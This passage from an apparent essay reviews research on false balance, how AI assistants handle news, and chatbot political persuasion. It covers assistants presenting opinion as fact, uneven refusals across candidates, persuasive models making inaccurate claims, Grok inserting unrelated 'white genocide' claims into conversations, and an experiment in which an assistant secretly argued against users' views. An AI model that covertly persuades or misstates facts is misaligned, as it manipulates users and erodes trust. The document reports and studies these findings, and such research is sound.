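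The largest group of articles, 52.65%, gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural variation explained everything. Another 35.29% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which the researchers considered closest to the scientific position. Only 5.88% presented the human contribution alone, and 6.18% emphasised doubts about it. The newspapers' coverage differed from the scientific consensus by a statistically significant amount in every year from 1990.

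Boykoff and Boykoff do not attribute this to partisan reporters. They cite earlier research that describes balance as a substitute for checking claims, which journalists seldom have the time or expertise to do. An AI system can search the scientific literature in minutes, so its developer has less excuse for relying on balance in this way.

The study also measured coverage of what governments should do about the warming. It treated immediate, mandatory action as the scientific consensus, and balanced reporting of the policy debate as another form of bias. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that there was false balance in coverage of the science, but objects that the study confused scientific findings with judgements about what people ought to do. This is a good objection, because the choice between a carbon tax and voluntary cuts depends partly on how people weigh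 costs and freedoms. An AI that treated both questions the same way would create false balance about the science or false certainty about the policy.

In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, published a review that found a similar problem in the broadcaster's science coverage. Its author, the geneticist Steve Jones, praised the coverage overall but found that programmes had applied the impartiality guidelines too rigidly and given marginal opinions too much attention, including on climate change and the MMR vaccine. He imagined a debate in which a mathematician says two plus two is four, an opponent says it is five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is about four and a half but the debate goes on. The BBC's standard was already *due* impartiality, which does not require equal time, so the fault lay mostly in how programme-makers applied it.

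Experiments have also tested how media coverage affects readers. In 2013 Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke randomly assigned more than 300 people to read one of four news articles. One article presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one presented only the claims for it, one presented only the claims against it, and one covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that medical experts were divided. Their belief that experts were divided helped explain their lower certainty.

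Telling readers how many experts are on each side may not be enough to offset the effect of quoting one from each. In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler gave every participant a complete count of the experts on a panel who took each side of an issue. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were split. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

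Another remedy is to warn readers beforehand. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker reported in 2017 that an article giving climate contrarians equal space lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement. Telling readers about the consensus first, or explaining how the misleading technique works, neutralised the effect. In either setting, an AI could likewise state the weight of the evidence before describing a minority view.

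The experiments measured beliefs soon after people read a short text, so they show that false balance can mislead but not how long the effect lasts. Participants also could not ask questions, whereas someone in a chat could ask how many scientists hold the minority view. But Koehler's result suggests that knowing the number may not fully correct the impression left by two opposing views.

AI systems can also be too balanced. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions, which they thought a model should answer directly. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Both models are old, and the researchers say their choice of the right response is subjective. Human rights are a matter of values,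 so "false balance" is not quite the right term, but the exception for fundamental democratic principles in British broadcasting law reflects a similar choice.

### Do people notice that an opinion is an opinion?

A norm that allows labelled opinions depends on people noticing and understanding the labels. Researchers at the University of Texas's Center for Media Engagement tested this with articles labelled as news, analysis, opinion or sponsored content. Nearly half the participants did not notice whether their article had a label. Those who said they had seen one often could not recall which, and the labels did not increase trust.

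Many people also find it hard to separate fact from opinion unaided. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 5,035 American adults to classify ten statements as factual or opinion. Five were factual, meaning that evidence could prove or disprove them, and five were opinions. Only 26% classified all the factual statements correctly, and 35% all the opinions, although most people got at least three right in each set. Republicans and Democrats were both more likely to call a statement factual when it appealed to their own side. This is a problem for labels, because readers who already agree with an opinion are the most likely to take it for a fact.

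Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that an average of 24% of respondents in nine countries had, in the past week, seen content labelled as made with AI. The figure does not show how many labels people encountered and overlooked. Such labels identify the author rather than the kind of statement, so "Written with AI" at the top of an article on the wealth tax does not help readers separate the revenue figures from the view that the tax is fair.

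People who understand a label may still be influenced. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that models can affect users' political decisions even when users know about the models' biases. They propose a "political nutrition label", which would describe a whole system's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social issues, and the possible sources of those leanings. The label could help someone choose an assistant, but it would not identify an opinion in a particular answer.

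An opinion can be easier to recognize in a chat than in a broadcast. Someone who asks an AI what it thinks of a wealth tax expects an opinion, and the AI can write "in my view" in the same sentence as the opinion. A radio listener who tunes in late may miss the label. In both settings, a label in the wording itself, repeated where needed, would work better than a heading and would be more likely to be kept when somebody quotes a single sentence.

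But a label doesn't help when the AI presents an opinion as a fact. A user who asks how a wealth tax works has not asked for an opinion, so they are unlikely to look for one in the AI's adjectives.

### How AI assistants handle the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how often AI assistants make this mistake. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free version of each assistant, in 14 languages, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from audience searches and ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

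Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. A problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Problem | Answers with a significant problem | Range across broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| **Any problem** | 45% | 26–67% |
| **Sources** | 31% | 14–51% |
| **Accuracy** | 20% | 8–40% |
| **Missing context** | 14% | 4–24% |
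| **Opinion presented as fact** | 6% | 1–17% |
| **Added opinion attributed to the broadcaster** | 6% | 2–15% |

The last row covers only the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content.

In one answer, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview with a politician. Copilot also presented the White House's account of how it had calculated tariffs as correct, although several economists had disputed that account. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics because SVT had reported what the critics said. An error like that can damage a broadcaster's reputation for impartiality even when its journalists have carefully attributed the criticism.

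The 6% rate for opinion presented as fact may understate the problem on contested questions, because many of the questions left little room for opinion. Of the answers about how many countries would host the World Cup, 9% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 40% of those about whether Orbán was a dictator. The study does not give separate rates of opinion presented as fact for contested questions, which would be the most useful figures for setting an opinion norm.

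Missing context can also favour one side. Copilot used an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but gave only one of them. ChatGPT made evidence look weaker than it was by saying that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events recorded in 2024. It left out that, according to its source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the events, including those 25. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, compared with around 10% for the other assistants. SVT suggested this was because Copilot's answers were the shortest.

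The study did not apply the same test to articles by human journalists, so it can't show whether assistants do worse than a newsroom. The reviewers worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences. Some of the variation between broadcasters may also reflect how strictly their staff judged. The models have changed greatly since mid-2025, and the share of BBC-reviewed answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the BBC's earlier test and this one.

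Coverage of an EBU event in July 2026 still used the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Other tests from 2026 suggest that the remaining problems concern judgement more than basic facts. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context, in ways that can subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested how chatbots and the AI summaries above search results handled false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The summaries are closer to a broadcast than the chatbots are. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, while the summaries did worse.

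The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) turns the findings into a standard for good answers. An assistant should attribute opinions accurately, include the points of view that a user needs to understand the issue, and make clear how certain a claim is. It should also show where it adds views or judgements of its own. The toolkit counts refusing a legitimate news question as a failure. Broadcasters with strict rules for their own presenters wrote the toolkit, but its standard is closer to labelled opinion than to complete reticence.

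### If every selection carries a view

Some critics think these efforts to separate fact from opinion miss a deeper problem. Even if every sentence in a report is accurate and correctly attributed, the choice of opening and wording can leave readers with different impressions. A report on the wealth tax might open with the number of children in poverty or with the number of millionaires who left the last country to try such a tax. It might call the tax a "levy on the super-rich" or a "tax on savings".

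Fisher and colleagues give the example of an AI that is asked what share of the budget should go to schools and replies that the current share is 30%. The reply may seem to endorse that figure. They also argue that nobody can verify complete neutrality, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and outsiders cannot fully know a developer's intentions. The training data and the people who rate a model's answers introduce further leanings, sometimes unintentionally.

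They answer their own argument by quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Some descriptions of a tax are more slanted than others, even if none is perfectly neutral. "An annual tax of 2% on wealth above £10 million" is not neutral in every respect, since somebody chose to mention the threshold, but it is fairer than "levy on the super-rich" or "tax on savings". Editors regularly judge one headline to be more loaded than another, and they don't need a perfect standard to do so.

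The argument that impartiality is impossible does count against an AI that claims to have no slant at all. Withholding opinions may also be less safe than it first appears, because a model that never states an opinion still chooses which facts to give and in what order. A rule against saying "I think" therefore covers only the most visible part of its influence.

### Choosing for a listener who cannot ask

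The editor of a news bulletin chooses the subjects as well as the facts about each one. Listeners who hear every day about tax avoidance by the rich, and never about firms moving abroad, may come to think that only tax avoidance is a problem, even if every item is balanced. In a chat, the user usually chooses the subject, but when somebody asks an AI for today's news, it has to choose the stories as an editor would.

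A chat user can also ask for what the AI left out. Someone who reads the case for a wealth tax can get the case against it within seconds, while a radio listener has to look elsewhere. This is a good reason to require more care in choosing what goes into a bulletin, and to accept a shorter first answer in a chat.

But the chance to ask only helps people who know that something is missing. A user who read that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 events would have had no reason to ask how many of them researchers had studied. Most users don't check sources either; according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. More people may ask follow-up questions, because that takes less effort than opening a source, but an AI can't assume that they will. If it gives one side first,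 it should at least say that there is another.

Random variation between answers also matters more in a bulletin than in a chat. Fisher and colleagues point out that a model could be neutral on average and still give a biased answer. Suppose a model's answers about the wealth tax each lean slightly one way or the other, and the leanings cancel out over a thousand answers. A thousand chat users who each received a different answer would be treated fairly as a group, but if a station broadcast one of those answers to a thousand listeners, they would all hear the same lean.

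Bulletins are easier to check and correct than chats. An editor can read a script before it goes out, whereas nobody can review millions of private answers in advance. A station can also correct an omission in a later programme, and Ofcom judges whether views receive due weight "over appropriate timeframes" rather than minute by minute. A chatbot's first answer may be its only chance to be fair, because the user may never return to the subject. A developer could therefore require a person to check what each AI bulletin includes and leaves out, and test large samples of first chat answers to see which arguments they regularly omit.

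## How far a conversation moves one person, compared with a fixed message

People who want stricter rules for broadcasting often assume that a message sent to millions also has an unusually strong effect on each person who hears it. Language models make this easier to test, because the same model can write a fixed text about a wealth tax and argue the same case in conversation. Researchers can randomly assign people to one or the other and compare how far their opinions move.

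### A nine-minute chat against 200 words

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared conversations with a fixed message as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about an assigned political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with an AI instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Other participants read a fixed 200-word message written by an AI, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again.

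The researchers measured persuasion in percentage points on the rating scale. If average agreement were 50 in the control group and 60 among people who had talked with the AI, the effect would be 10 points. This is not the share of people who changed sides, because the same average could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way.

With GPT-4o, the conversation moved people 2.94 points, or 41%, further than the static message. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. By these figures, the static messages moved readers about 7 points and the conversations a little over 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. The follow-up measured only conversations, so it does not show whether the effect of a static message fades faster.

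The static message thus had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect in much less time. In three experiments with 4,829 people, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written messages changed policy views about as much as human-written ones. An AI-written radio editorial could therefore be quite persuasive even though nobody can reply to it.

### An experiment that found no advantage

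*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from conversation in two American experiments from May 2024. One experiment, on immigration, had 1,862 participants, and the other, on political topics in schools, had 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move people away from their starting views in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the reader, a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew on the participant's own experience and doubts instead of supplying arguments.

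Almost every approach moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on views on immigration.

These results conflict less with the British ones than they seem to. If a static message moves people 3 points, a conversation that is 41% more persuasive adds only about 1.2 points. The American experiments could have missed that, since they could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points. But this can't fully explain the conflict, because the static messages sometimes did better than the conversations.

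The conversations also differed. The American ones lasted a few minutes at most, and the researchers told GPT-4 to imitate how ordinary citizens persuade each other. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in every condition, so their conversations mostly presented the same case in another form. In the British study, the AI had more time to add new material. Perhaps conversation persuades mainly because it lets the AI say more.

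### Against campaign advertisements

A video is closer to a broadcast than a short text is. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared conversations with four chatbots to a video of 30 to 60 seconds, in which a human advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The experiment ran in August 2025 and had 12,988 participants across two issues. The video raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbot conversations raised it by 20.3 points on average.

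The other issue was a higher minimum wage, which the chatbots argued against. A technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the participants. The advertisement's estimated effect was 5.9 points and the chatbots' was 13.6, but this comparison is weaker because the two groups came from different studies. Both sets of figures count people who supported or opposed a policy, so they can't be compared with movements on a 0–100 scale.

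The chatbots also had an advantage in length, writing a median of 614 words per conversation, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. The conversations persuaded more of their participants but may not have been more persuasive per minute of attention.

Conversations with chatbots can also change opinions about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a conversation of about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. The Spokesman-Review reports that chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing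 for left-leaning ones. An AI could therefore accept requests from one side as readily as from the other and still serve one side's supporters worse.

### Interaction or information?

The British experiments suggest that the amount of information in a conversation strongly affects how persuasive it is. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the experimental conditions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

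The 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders was a more direct test. Hackenburg and colleagues put both in the same kind of text conversation, without telling participants which they were talking to. The table shows how far each group moved people on a 0–100 scale, compared with a chat about something non-political, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
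|---|---|---|
| **Randomly chosen laypeople** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Best performers in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All these people could listen and reply, yet the laypeople moved opinion less than the 200-word messages did in the 2025 study. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different issues, but it counts against the idea that interaction is persuasive by itself.

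The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, compared with 54 words and about 95 seconds for the elite debaters. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It could still respond to each person over about as many turns as before, but the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12.

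An hour-long broadcast documentary on the wealth tax might make more claims than a nine-minute chat, so conversation's 41% and 52% advantages over a 200-word text might not hold against it. A fair test would compare a conversation with a fixed text that makes the same number of claims. The American experiments came closest to this, since their conversations and messages made similar arguments, and conversation had no clear advantage in them.

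Interaction may still help the AI choose which information to give, because a chatbot can ask about a person's objections, which a documentary-maker has to guess. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, a 2025 paper, describes follow-up tests of conversations that had weakened belief in conspiracy theories. The conversations worked when the AI answered a person's own reasons with evidence, but the effect disappeared when the AI had to argue without counterevidence.

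Chen and colleagues found less support for the role of information in persuasion. In their second experiment, with 6,157 people, telling the model to rely on information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Explicit sources and numbers had no significant association with persuasion, but urging people to take a specific action was strongly associated with it. The amount of information probably explains much of AI's advantage over human persuaders, but the best way to use information seems to vary by model.

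Information is also not always accurate. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. In the contest with human persuaders, whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. In a chat or a script, limiting one-sided lists of claims and checking their accuracy would therefore do more to curb this kind of persuasion than banning stated opinions.

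Most of the effect also wears off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### From agreeing to acting

A small change of opinion may matter little if nobody acts on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults whether they would sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation averaging seven minutes increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second,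 compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

AI can also persuade people to give money. In the contest with human persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

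The methods that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effects on opinion and on signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In the second study, presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined several methods. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while behaviour changed mainly among people who already supported it.

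An AI that helped a supporter of the wealth tax plan when and how to sign a petition might change what that person did without changing their opinion. A norm about stating or arguing for views would not cover this. The petition study did not include a static message, so it can't show that conversation is better than a broadcast at getting people to act. The comparison between conversations and static messages is based on attitudes, and the study's researchers warn that such comparisons may not carry over to behaviour.

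### What tailoring adds

Experiments have found only small effects from tailoring messages to the reader, though tailoring is one of the main reasons people give for worrying about private chats. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts compared GPT-4 messages tailored to a particular reader with untargeted ones. The tailored messages were no more persuasive, even when the researchers used more personal attributes or different ones. The researchers suggested that the best arguments for a policy may work on most people, or that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe.

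If GPT-4's misjudgements were the cause, better models should gain more from tailoring. The 2025 British experiments tested this with models up to GPT-4.5. The researchers gave the AI the person's initial rating and reasons, trained models on personal data such as age, ideology and party, or used such data to select the most persuasive of several possible replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any study. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring, though they note that some researchers have found significant benefits.

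The AIs without personal data still read everything participants wrote during the conversation, so the 0.43 points are the benefit of having extra information about a person on top of being able to respond to them. If someone says that a wealth tax would force farmers to sell land, an AI that knows nothing else about them can still address farmland. The experiments also gave the models only modest profiles. An assistant that remembers months of someone's conversations might know far more, so the results may not apply to it.

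On present evidence, banning a chatbot from using personal data would make it only slightly less persuasive, though there may be other reasons for a ban, such as privacy or fairness to the listener. A broadcaster also loses little persuasive power by being unable to tailor its message to each listener. The difference in persuasive power between chat and broadcast would have to come mainly from the amount of information and the chance to answer objections.

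### What suspicion removes

People may resist an AI they believe is on the other political side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held views on economics that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to remain truthful and had three exchanges to persuade each person of the consensus view.

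Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version added true information about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The researchers found suitable facts and photographs for both Democrats and Republicans.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. The share of people who completely abandoned their original view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% after the stronger one. People who had read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more.

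Another group read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The warning didn't say in which direction, and it had no detectable effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. A standard notice under every answer may therefore do little to protect users. Users seem to become more resistant when they learn which way the system leans, as regular viewers of a partisan television channel often learn about the channel.

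But suspicion also made people less willing to accept well-supported corrections. This gives developers a practical reason to avoid a partisan reputation in any setting. If an assistant became known for favouring higher taxes, people who oppose them might be harder to persuade when it corrected a mistake about tax revenue. The news agency that restricts what opinions its reporters express in public has a similar concern.

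### Models that nobody told to persuade

Most of the models in these experiments were told to win an argument. Opinion norms usually concern something less deliberate, such as an assistant that gives its view when asked or describes one side's policies more warmly. Fewer experiments cover this, and several of them used models that are now old.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered American voters while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected presidential candidates. Most had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three leaned towards Biden. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. Nearly 20% of Trump's initial supporters became less supportive of him, and 24% of initially neutral participants moved towards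 Biden.

The lean was also measurable when nobody asked the models for an opinion. In a separate test, 18 models refused 35.6% of requests to describe negative effects of Biden's policies but only 16.9% of the same requests about Trump's, which is a failure of even-handedness. The study could not establish which features of the conversations had changed people's minds, although neutral voters moved further when the model's answers leaned further towards Biden.

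Other researchers gave chatbots a slant or a set of values. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes a University of Washington study of 299 Republicans and Democrats, which included obscure issues such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that the slanted chatbots often swayed people by reframing a topic. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found that framing mattered when 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending. People whose chatbot framed the subject around particular values made different budget choices from those with a neutral chatbot.

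A default lean can also affect people who only read a fixed text. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia summaries and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which was instructed to write as a historian and teacher. The AI summaries were factually accurate, but their readers gave more liberal answers on related issues, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia readers.

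The default summary's difference of 0.1 from Wikipedia is small, but it is about half the 0.21 difference found when the researchers deliberately gave GPT-4o a liberal framing. This experiment is probably the closest to a search summary or an AI-written news item, because readers wanted information and could not reply.

None of these studies compared a conversation with a fixed text by the same model when it was not instructed to persuade, which is the comparison most useful for setting an opinion norm. If conversation persuades mainly because it lets an AI give more arguments for one side, the advantage may shrink when the AI has no side to argue for. It could also remain, because a user who keeps asking questions gets more answers that lean the same way. The larger figures for models instructed to persuade are best treated as evidence about advocacy, and they don't justify an equally strict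 norm for an assistant that briefly answers a request for its opinion.

### Paid attention and ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid participants and assigned them a subject. Someone who would normally close the app after two sentences about tax policy might keep reading during a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this lack of engagement outside surveys as a major obstacle to large-scale persuasion, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports little effect when an assistant worked persuasion into ordinary use. Paid participants also gave the static messages more attention than many people give the radio while cooking, so both formats may persuade less in everyday life.

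The written messages used in place of broadcasts lack features that could make a real broadcast more persuasive. Participants read a 200-word message once, with no familiar presenter, music or pictures. A listener may hear the same station every morning for years and trust its newsreader more than an unfamiliar text in a survey. But people also return to the same chatbot, so a single session with an unfamiliar one may understate the influence of an assistant they have come to trust.

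Ordinary chats may also be less interactive than those in the experiments. A user who asks whether a wealth tax would work, reads one reply and closes the app has in effect read a static message.

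## How influence adds up across an audience

If a million people ask the same assistant about a wealth tax and each reads one reply, its developer reaches as many people as a popular radio programme. A change to the model's training or instructions can alter all the replies at once. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* recounts that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This control is the basis for the claim that one model talking privately to millions of people is in effect a broadcaster.

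A source's total influence on a question is the number of people it reaches, multiplied by the share of them who meet the view, multiplied by the average effect on those who do. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, 2% of them ask about the wealth tax in a given month, and the answers move those 200,000 people by an average of 3 points, for a total of 600,000 points. A radio station with 500,000 listeners would have the same total influence if they all heard an item on the tax and it moved them by an average of 1.2 points. Companies publish their number of users, but the comparison with broadcasting depends just as much on the other two quantities.

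### Why a shared source matters

Multiplying the average effect by the audience size gives the total influence only if the average is known. Often nobody knows in advance which way a model's answers will lean. The total then depends on whether the leanings cancel out across the audience, as those of a million separate accountants partly would.

Suppose each of *N* conversations about the wealth tax moves its listener's support up or down. The expected shift is zero, with a standard deviation of *s* points, which is roughly the size of a typical shift. The correlation between any two listeners' shifts is *r*. When *r* is 0, one listener's shift doesn't help predict another's, and when *r* is 1, all listeners shift by the same amount in the same direction.

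The average shift is the sum of all the shifts divided by *N*. The variance of the sum includes *s*² for each of the *N* listeners. It also includes *rs*² for each pairing of one listener with a different one, and there are *N*(*N* − 1) of these if both orders count. Dividing by *N*² gives:

Variance of the average shift = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

The term (1 − *r*)/*N* represents chance variation in individual conversations, and it shrinks as the audience grows. The term *r* represents correlated influence, the part the conversations have in common, and it stays the same however many people take part. The table shows the result for a million conversations with *s* = 2 points. The last column gives the number of fully independent conversations that would leave the average equally uncertain.

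| Correlation (*r*) | Standard deviation of the average shift (points) | Equivalent number of independent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.002 | 1,000,000 |
| **0.01** | 0.2 | 100 |
| **0.25** | 1 | 4 |
| **1** | 2 | 1 |

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real model, but they show that a weak correlation can have a large effect. At *r* = 0.01, two users' shifts would be almost unrelated, yet average opinion would typically move 100 times as far as it would with independent advisers.

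A correlation of 0.25 could arise if four equally popular models leaned independently and each moved all its users by the same amount. Two people picked at random would then have a one-in-four chance of using the same model. Adding models with different leanings would reduce the shift in average opinion, but adding users would not. Most of the models that Stray and colleagues tested leaned the same way, so the real correlation may be higher.

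The formula also applies to radio. Listeners all hear the same words, but some are already convinced and others dislike the presenter, so a broadcast has a correlation below 1. A chatbot's varied answers probably lower the correlation further, though not to zero if the model tends to favour one side.

The formula does not include time. An audience that hears a bulletin at eight o'clock and an audience that consults one model over a month can be equally correlated, because the correlation comes from the shared source, whenever people encounter it. Timing still matters because the effects of persuasion fade. A slant that people encountered in March may have mostly lost its effect by an election in November.

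If the model favoured a random side in each chat, the shared lean would disappear, but every user would still get a slanted answer. Making each answer less one-sided is better because it reduces *s*, which reduces the shift at any correlation. A model that agreed with each user would also leave the average roughly unchanged, but it might push supporters and opponents of the tax further apart. A small average shift therefore doesn't prove that a model has little influence.

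### How many conversations equal a broadcast

In the British experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a conversation shifted people's opinions 41% to 52% more than a static message did. If a broadcast has the same effect on each person as the static message, conversations with about 660,000 to 710,000 people would have the same total effect as a broadcast to a million.

This break-even assumes that every listener pays attention to the broadcast and every user discusses the subject. The second assumption is much less realistic. If only one user in ten ever raised the wealth tax, the assistant would need 6.6 to 7.1 million users to match the broadcast's million listeners. The largest assistants have far more users than that, but the example shows that when few users discuss a subject, their low share can outweigh conversation's advantage in persuasiveness. Based on the American experiments that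 found no such advantage, the assistant would need as many users as the broadcast has listeners, even if every user raised the subject.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

In their eight-week experiment, published in November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured both how many users encountered a view and how much it shifted their opinions. They invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom-built assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. It offered web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and people who already used AI could carry over their preferences. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups.

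For 1,422 of the users, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The assistant was to add a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, when the user was already discussing a topic like jobs, taxes or money. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction. At the end, each user in one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

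Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations) towards the side the assistant argued. The single open conversation moved them 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations), about ten times as far. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot measure. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, and the hidden persuasion shifted it by 1, which was not distinguishable from zero.

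Many participants never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned universal basic income (UBI) to only a third of the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers then put an economics story in every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60%. Even so, UBI came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

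Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who met the argument because of the instruction. This is a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Full exposure would have roughly doubled the overall effect, but matching the open conversation would have required a tenfold increase. Participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings for UBI received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The hidden mentions were also brief, with sentences naming UBI totaling a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

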